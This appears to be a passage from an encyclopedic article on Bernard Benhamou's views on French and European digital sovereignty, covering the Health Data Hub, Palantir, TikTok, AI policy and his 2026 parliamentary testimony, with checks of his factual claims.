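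Beyond his concerns about surveillance, Benhamou told deputies in 2020 that the project combined everything that had gone wrong in French industrial policy, because nobody had properly considered its effect on French technology companies or on the health system in the long run. He feared that the large platforms would use what they knew about people to sell individually priced insurance, undermining a French system that pools the risk. This is a reasonable worry about the platforms in general, but a hosting contract does not entitle Microsoft to use patients' records this way.

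In April 2022 he told Souveraine Tech that the hub had still not received most of the data, including the largest file, held by the national health insurance fund. The fund's council opposed the transfer, but its opinion was only advisory. He also suspected that the government would meet its promise by moving the hub to Bleu, a venture in which Orange and Capgemini would run Microsoft's technology. He said the data would "absolutely not" be safe from FISA there. That claim is too categorical, because FISA orders go to providers within American jurisdiction and two French companies were to run Bleu. The remaining risk would therefore depend on what access Microsoft kept through updates and technical support.

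Microsoft was still hosting the hub when the two-year deadline passed in November 2022. In December 2023 the CNIL authorised the hub to keep a new research database on Azure for three years, but regretted that no European provider could meet the hub's needs. In July 2025 the government was still looking for a replacement host. Benhamou's prediction about enforcement held up well in this case, since a minister had promised to leave Microsoft and the lack of an agreed European alternative delayed the move for years. His critics could answer that the delay also shows how far European suppliers had fallen behind.

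### Palantir and the intelligence service

Palantir is an American company whose software combines large sets of data, such as phone records, travel and bank transfers, and lets an investigator search for links between them. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, chose it in 2016, after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, and renewed the contract in 2019. Benhamou objected that the state was delegating part of a strategic function to a foreign company that had received early money from the CIA's investment fund.

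The legal risk differs from the one at the Health Data Hub. French officials have said that the software runs on the DGSI's own closed systems. If so, Palantir does not hold the files, and an American order to the company would produce little unless its engineers could extract them. The more immediate problem is that the DGSI depends on Palantir for updates and repairs, and the longer analysts build their work around its product, the harder it becomes to switch.

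The government defended Palantir as a temporary choice, made because no European product was ready. In 2019 Benhamou told the senators that France had wanted to develop an alternative with Germany, but that it did not yet exist. In 2020 Paris hospitals turned down Palantir's free offer to manage their Covid data, a decision Benhamou cited with approval to deputies, while Britain's National Health Service accepted a free offer from the company. The DGSI kept using Palantir, which announced a further three-year renewal in December 2025, nearly ten years after the initial choice.

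### Critics of digital sovereignty

Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's inventors and then a Google vice-president, told the Senate mission in December 2013 that states could no longer shelter behind sovereignty. He said harmful acts online affect other countries, just as polluting a river harms the next country downstream. He wanted governments, companies and others to share responsibility. Google had an obvious interest in weaker national control, but Cerf's objection still applies to any policy that treats the internet as a set of separate territories. It is weaker against Benhamou's narrower demand that a state choose carefully who holds its medical records.

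Others have found the concept hard to define. Ménissier (2021), in *Les formes imparfaites de la souveraineté numérique*, describes a widespread feeling that the inherited idea of sovereignty no longer fits technological and economic reality. Benhamou usually responded that people had asked him what digital sovereignty meant when the institute began but hardly ever asked any more. This shows that the term had become familiar, not that its meaning had become clear. His headquarters test is more useful because it gives a definite answer in a given case. In 2022 he used it to criticise the European Commission for awarding a sensitive telecoms contract to British Telecom. But the test doesn't account for a European company's dependence on American chips or software. The French state did not set up an observatory to measure such dependencies until January 2026, as announced in Haut-commissariat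 à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Lancement de l’Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique* (2026).

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who share Benhamou's goal. In *Souveraineté numérique, une occasion manquée*, the entrepreneur Krim (2023) blames France's dependence partly on the state's loss of its own computing capacity, and also on the decline of the telecoms industry and a growth model that relied on American platforms. The state's lost capacity weakens the case for public purchasing, because officials who cannot judge a young company's software will tend to buy the best-known product.

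In *Confiance numérique ou autonomie, il faut choisir*, Smets (2023), who runs the free software company Nexedi, argues that French rules for "trusted" cloud services and the growing volume of EU regulation favour American technology over European. He agrees with Benhamou that such services may remain open to foreign access. But he thinks European regulation is driving customers away from local companies, which Benhamou expected it to help. Smets also warns that large centralised clouds increase the risk of a general breakdown, even if a European company runs them.

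## Artificial intelligence and platforms, 2023–2026

On 4 May 2023 Benhamou testified under oath to a Senate inquiry into TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. Most of his earlier warnings had concerned American companies. Over the next three years he extended them to Chinese platforms and artificial intelligence, and his view of the United States became more negative.

### TikTok

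TikTok chooses videos based partly on what a person has watched and whom they interact with. In the Sénat's *La tactique TikTok* (2023), Benhamou said that the app can also capture voice and face prints, and that a Chinese company cannot refuse to give such data to its government. He argued that storing the data in the United States would not solve the problem because outsiders still could not inspect the code. He thought China's intelligence services would be failing at their job if they did not make use of TikTok.

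This is mostly an argument about motive and opportunity. He had one documented case, in which TikTok used location data to follow journalists while looking for a leak. But he told the senators that his institute had never studied TikTok and that it was still unknown how harmful it was. The inquiry's own findings were more concrete. According to the Sénat summary, TikTok needs the patents, technology and engineers of ByteDance's Beijing arm, which the Chinese authorities control through a "golden share", a stake with special rights.

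In April 2026 Benhamou told deputies that he had recommended to the TikTok inquiry that Europe ban the app in its current form. The inquiry's 2023 minutes contain no such recommendation. When the chairman asked about bans on officials' work phones, Benhamou called them the bare minimum for state security and only the beginning. The Assemblée nationale held a separate TikTok inquiry in 2025, but there is no sign that he testified to it. He may have made the recommendation in writing or remembered his evidence as firmer than it was.

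By 2026, Benhamou wanted TikTok to cut its ownership and technology ties to China. That would address Chinese access to user data but not the addictive design he also condemned, since a European owner would have the same reason to keep people watching.

In 2023, Benhamou insisted that China and the United States were not comparable because their values and strategic interests were so different. In 2026, he told deputies that China, Russia and the United States all wanted to weaken Europe.

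### The 2025 report and the ministerial mission

The ISN wrote its report on AI with iDFRights, a digital rights institute whose president, Jean-Marie Cavada, is a journalist and former member of the European Parliament. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 7* (2025), he argues that ChatGPT made the EU's AI Act partly obsolete before the act reached the Parliament.

The report, *Artificial Intelligence: Challenges and Prospects for Human Rights in Europe*, came out in early April 2025. Szczepanski's *JM Cavada and B Benhamou* (2025) described it on 9 April as just published. Benhamou later said it had gone before both chambers of parliament. On 4 March, a month before publication, he and Cavada had also spoken in a debate on AI strategy, listed in the Assemblée nationale's *3e séance du mardi 4 mars 2025* (2025).

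BeTomorrow, a technology company that contributed to the report, summarises it in *A strategic report for democratic, transparent, and sovereign governance of artificial intelligence*. The two institutes warned that Europe depended on foreign technology, and that AI could be used to watch people, manipulate opinion, erode social rights and threaten cultural work. Their recommendations covered regulation, training, responsible innovation and public governance, and aimed at a "third European path". Almost anyone could accept headings this broad. According to Szczepanski, the two men also wanted transparent algorithms and a European industrial policy for AI.

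Benhamou had explained the transparency part to the senators in 2023. He wanted what the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls "qualified" transparency, in which competent people examine in detail how an algorithm works. The state would need its own experts and outside partners. Such an examination is more useful than publishing code that few citizens can read. With a language model, however, reading the code explains little, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so inspectors would have to test the model itself.

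In April 2026, Benhamou said that a minister had called on him a few months earlier for a mission on digital sovereignty. He said that when he described the government's record as mixed, one of the minister's advisers corrected him and called it schizophrenic. He named neither the minister nor the mission, which remains unidentified. *Mission de préfiguration d’un observatoire de souveraineté numérique* (Amabile, Jolie and de Mercey, 2025), a preparatory study for a digital sovereignty observatory, is one candidate, but three state engineers wrote it and reported in July 2025, and nothing connects Benhamou with their work.

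### The dangers he described in April 2026

On 2 April 2026 Benhamou appeared before an Assemblée nationale inquiry into France's digital dependencies. Cyrielle Chatelain, the rapporteur, asked him to declare any interests that might influence his evidence. In the minutes (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2026), he takes the oath and describes his career but does not say whether he has any such interests, so the hearing did not reveal who funds the ISN.

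He began by saying that more than 80% of the technology used in Europe comes from elsewhere, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, wrote that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The figure is a crude measure of risk, since a foreign phone does not expose a country in the same way as a foreign cloud holding medical records.

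Benhamou also said that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 72% of the European cloud market. The research firm Synergy published that figure in 2022, but by July 2025 it estimated their share at 70% and that of European providers at about 15%. His figure was slightly out of date, but the difference does not affect his argument.

On political manipulation, he cited a recent study in *Nature* showing that language models were four times as effective as a traditional political campaign at changing opinions. This is almost certainly *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin and colleagues in December 2025. In their American experiment, about 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies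 had found for political adverts. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

Benhamou overstated the result. The study compared a chatbot conversation to an advert, not to a whole campaign, and its participants had agreed to take part. A real campaign would first have to persuade people to talk to its chatbot. The study supports his more modest point that these systems do more than supply information.

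He also feared surveillance, and contrasted Europe with China's "social credit". In 2023 he told the senators that this system scored all 1.4 billion Chinese people. In practice it has mostly consisted of blacklists, company ratings and local trials, with no single national score for individuals. He was also wrong to say that the first Trump administration had wanted to impose genetic tests in companies. A 2017 bill in Congress would have let employers charge more for health insurance to staff who withheld genetic information from workplace health schemes, but it never became law.

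Benhamou said that many companies had stopped taking on interns and junior staff, and that the ISN's report therefore also raised the concern that AI was reducing hiring. He gave no figures.

Benhamou's example of a company resisting surveillance was partly wrong. He said that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had clashed with his "former employer" after refusing to let his tools be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Amodei's former employer is OpenAI, but the dispute was with the Pentagon. According to CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to let the army use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The correct account would have served Benhamou better, because it shows Washington punishing an American company for setting limits on its product.

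Benhamou did not discuss the possibility that humans could lose control of AI systems. He had come closest in 2023, when Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly asked about testing products before release. He acknowledged that even the scientists who build AI systems cannot predict their answers, but said that regulators should still try. His larger fear, taken from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, was that AI could take over the shaping of opinions and cultures. He worried about the "handful of individuals" who would hold this power, not about machines acting for themselves.

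### His remedies

Benhamou wanted a "Buy European Act" to make public bodies favour European suppliers, and again called for a European version of the Small Business Act. The latter would not necessarily reduce dependence on American technology, because a small French company that resells Microsoft software could win a contract under it.

Benhamou believed that about 27% of American federal purchasing went to small firms, and told the deputies to check. The official target is 23%, and the recent result has been about 28%. He gave no source for his claim that a euro of public orders is worth seven euros of subsidy to a company. He described the small-firm measure as almost free. It needs no new budget, but the state would spend more if the smaller supplier charged more, or get a worse product if the supplier's offering was weaker.

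His most expensive proposal was for the 27 EU countries to borrow jointly to invest in technology. He said that Draghi had proposed €800 billion a year for ten years. Draghi's estimate of €750–800 billion covered all the extra public and private investment Europe needed. The largest part was for energy, and about €150 billion was for digital technology. A European Parliament report more modestly proposes extra money for European digital infrastructure in the EU's next long-term budget.

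Benhamou also wanted European companies to merge into groups large enough to compete worldwide. He blamed the Commission for preventing such mergers because it feared higher prices, and wanted it to consider the loss of European innovation too. He had earlier argued for blocking Facebook's acquisitions because they harmed innovation. The same test can justify both positions, but a regulator would have to explain why Facebook's size threatens innovation if larger European companies would help it.

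These companies would follow a "third way" between Chinese mass surveillance and American "illiberalism", starting in fields such as health, energy and sustainable development. He had warned in 2020 of individually priced health insurance, and he imagined digital health services built around shared social protection.

He mocked an earlier French plan to support 34 industries: "When you choose 34, you choose none." His own list was shorter but still long, and he did not say which sectors he would drop. It had much the same four as in 2019, plus AI, robotics, energy technology, encryption and possibly data storage in DNA.

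### The debate with Bonnet and Chatelain

Benhamou had quoted with approval Vladimir Putin's remark that the leading countries in AI will dominate the world. Nicolas Bonnet, an Ecologist deputy, questioned this. He could see how medical or military AI might give a country power, but doubted that everyday chatbots did. In reply, Benhamou cited the *Nature* study and the falling cost of disinformation, saying that a bot could now replace a "troll farm" for $400 a month.

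His reply gives Europeans a good reason to care who runs a popular chatbot, but it does not show that a country must build its own to avoid domination. In 2023, Benhamou had interpreted Putin's remark more narrowly, as a remark about political control of a population.

Bonnet also doubted that letting data centres spread across France would increase its sovereignty while three American companies dominated the market. Benhamou mentioned data centres' role in American growth but did not address Bonnet's doubt. Bonnet was right by Benhamou's own headquarters test. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a Commission forecast that the same three companies will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028.

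Bonnet's alternative was open software, which anyone may inspect, modify and reuse. He thought it could give Europe a model of its own, and that creating identical giants under European law would not solve everything. Benhamou saw no conflict between the two approaches. He said that open source was an industry too, and that Google had built Android on free software.

Android is an awkward example for him. Its core code is open, but Google kept control through its app store and the conditions it set for phone makers. In 2018 the Commission fined Google more than €4 billion over some of those conditions. Open code can coexist with heavy dependence on one company. Bonnet had asked whether open software could replace the giants, but Benhamou showed only that it can make money.

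Chatelain, also an Ecologist, pressed him on monopoly, asking how large a European company should become and what would stop it from locking in its customers and lobbying against regulation as Google and Microsoft had. Benhamou admitted that a European giant would probably behave in much the same way, including over tax, but said Europe could contain it because it would not have the American government behind it.

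That is a serious argument about foreign policy, but it offers little to the customers of a European monopoly. Chatelain replied that a company competing with Google on every layer of technology would probably need the same business model, because investors expected returns from lock-in, higher prices and personal data. She added that Kate Crawford, the AI researcher he had quoted, criticises these monopolies and would be unlikely to want European copies. As a final example, she said the state had no hold over Total, a French multinational, while fuel prices soared.

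Benhamou answered that technology cycles were getting shorter, which left room for new products, and that the state should fund basic research. He also wanted a single European capital market and warned that American money was financing successes such as Mistral, the French AI developer. That warning was partly out of date, because the Dutch company ASML had become Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025.

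Benhamou never said how large was too large, or what would make a private European company serve the public. He also didn't explain why customers would leave American products that Chatelain described as easy to use and well integrated. Public purchasing could create some demand, but she had already told him that some companies said private spending mattered more. His emphasis on health is the most promising answer, because the state and public insurers pay for much of the health system and can set conditions for suppliers, but he did not make that argument.

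### Enforcement and the kill switch

Chatelain also asked whether Europe needed its own giants for this purpose, since American companies operating there already had to obey European law. She thought the problem might be enforcement, and blamed lobbying, slow procedures, Ireland's dependence on the companies and perhaps lenient penalties. Benhamou agreed that political will was lacking. He said the heaviest penalties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online content and platform risks, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on dominant platforms, had never been used. He added that no sanction had changed how the American companies worked.

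The first claim is accurate only of the maximum fines, which are 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 10% under the DMA, or 20% for repeat offences. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, well below 1% of their turnover. It fined X €120 million under the DSA that December. The second claim is too strong, since Apple relaxed some of its App Store rules in the EU after its fine.

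He was also wrong to say that Ireland gives the companies their fines back. The closest case is probably Apple's €13 billion in back taxes, which Ireland did not want but had to keep after losing in court in 2024.

Benhamou preferred American lawsuits that target the algorithm. He praised a New Mexico case in which Meta was held responsible for what its algorithm amplified and for seeking to addict users. He conceded that the damages were small but called the precedent devastating. That assessment is optimistic, because a trial verdict in one American state does not bind courts elsewhere. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Assemblée nationale's 2025 TikTok inquiry instead called for stricter application of the EU's DSA and stiffer penalties.

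Benhamou's last explanation for weak enforcement was the kill switch, the power of the United States to have a particular foreign user cut off from American digital services. It can do this through sanctions, which generally bar American companies from doing business with the person targeted and lead them to close that person's accounts. He said this had already happened to a magistrate of the International Criminal Court. He gave no name, but the French judge Nicolas Guillou described losing accounts with American companies after the United States sanctioned him in August 2025.

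The case shows that the power exists, but it is harder to prove that fear of it stops European governments from enforcing their laws. Benhamou said that former colleagues at the US State Department had told him of an order to block European regulation. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that the department was telling diplomats to lobby against the DSA, but the Commission still fined X four months later.

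### The June 2026 order on AI models

Ten weeks after the hearing, Washington used a similar power on AI. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, according to Ifri's *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*. *La Maison-Blanche force Anthropic à couper ses derniers modèles aux étrangers* (Storchan, 2026) identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign developers.

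Anthropic argued that Fable 5 was no riskier than other models on the market, but Amodei could not persuade the administration, according to Cafétech's *Rattrapé par Washington, Anthropic désactive son modèle Mythos*. Washington then began deciding which "trusted partners" could have the most advanced models. According to Cafétech's *La troublante volte-face américaine sur l’IA*, the Austrian digital minister responded by suggesting that the EU invite Anthropic to set up in Europe, which Cafétech considered unrealistic.

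The order supported Benhamou's warning more strongly than the sanctions on a single judge did, because it affected banks, law firms and government offices that had done nothing to provoke it. It is weaker evidence that Washington wanted to harm Europe. *Dependence Day?*, a note on the website of CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital technology, describes the order as part of a wider strategy of technological containment and links it to American alarm at the Chinese model DeepSeek. Europe may have lost access mainly because the United States was trying to keep its technology from China.

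Benhamou commented twice in June 2026. On 21 June he appeared with Julien Pillot in Atlantico's *Et si nous avions tout faux en focalisant sur notre souveraineté technologique* (2026). The article responded to the Dutch government's veto of an American group's takeover of Solvinity, a cloud company that hosts the login system for Dutch public services. Atlantico's introduction says the task is now to stop dependence from becoming a strategic vulnerability.

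On 30 June he returned to the subject in Atlantico's *IA : après les restrictions de modèles* (2026), whose full title describes the new selective permissions as "arbitrary". The introduction links the Dutch veto to the Cloud Act, FISA and a kill switch on American AI, and repeats the argument that enforcing regulation requires industrial champions.

The Cloud Act and FISA give American authorities access to data, whereas the June order took away a service, so the two risks need different protection. A hospital can guard against losing a service by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines. The American government cannot easily switch that copy off, although the hospital would still need chips and might not get later versions. The June order therefore strengthened the argument for open software that Bonnet made at the hearing.

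Building European champions would take much longer. La Grande Conversation's *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* (2026) supports protecting critical technology but expresses doubt that Europe can catch up with an American system so well established and far ahead. This is a bigger problem for Benhamou's hope for European companies on Google's scale than for his plan to start with health, where Europe already has the hospitals, patient records and public buyers.
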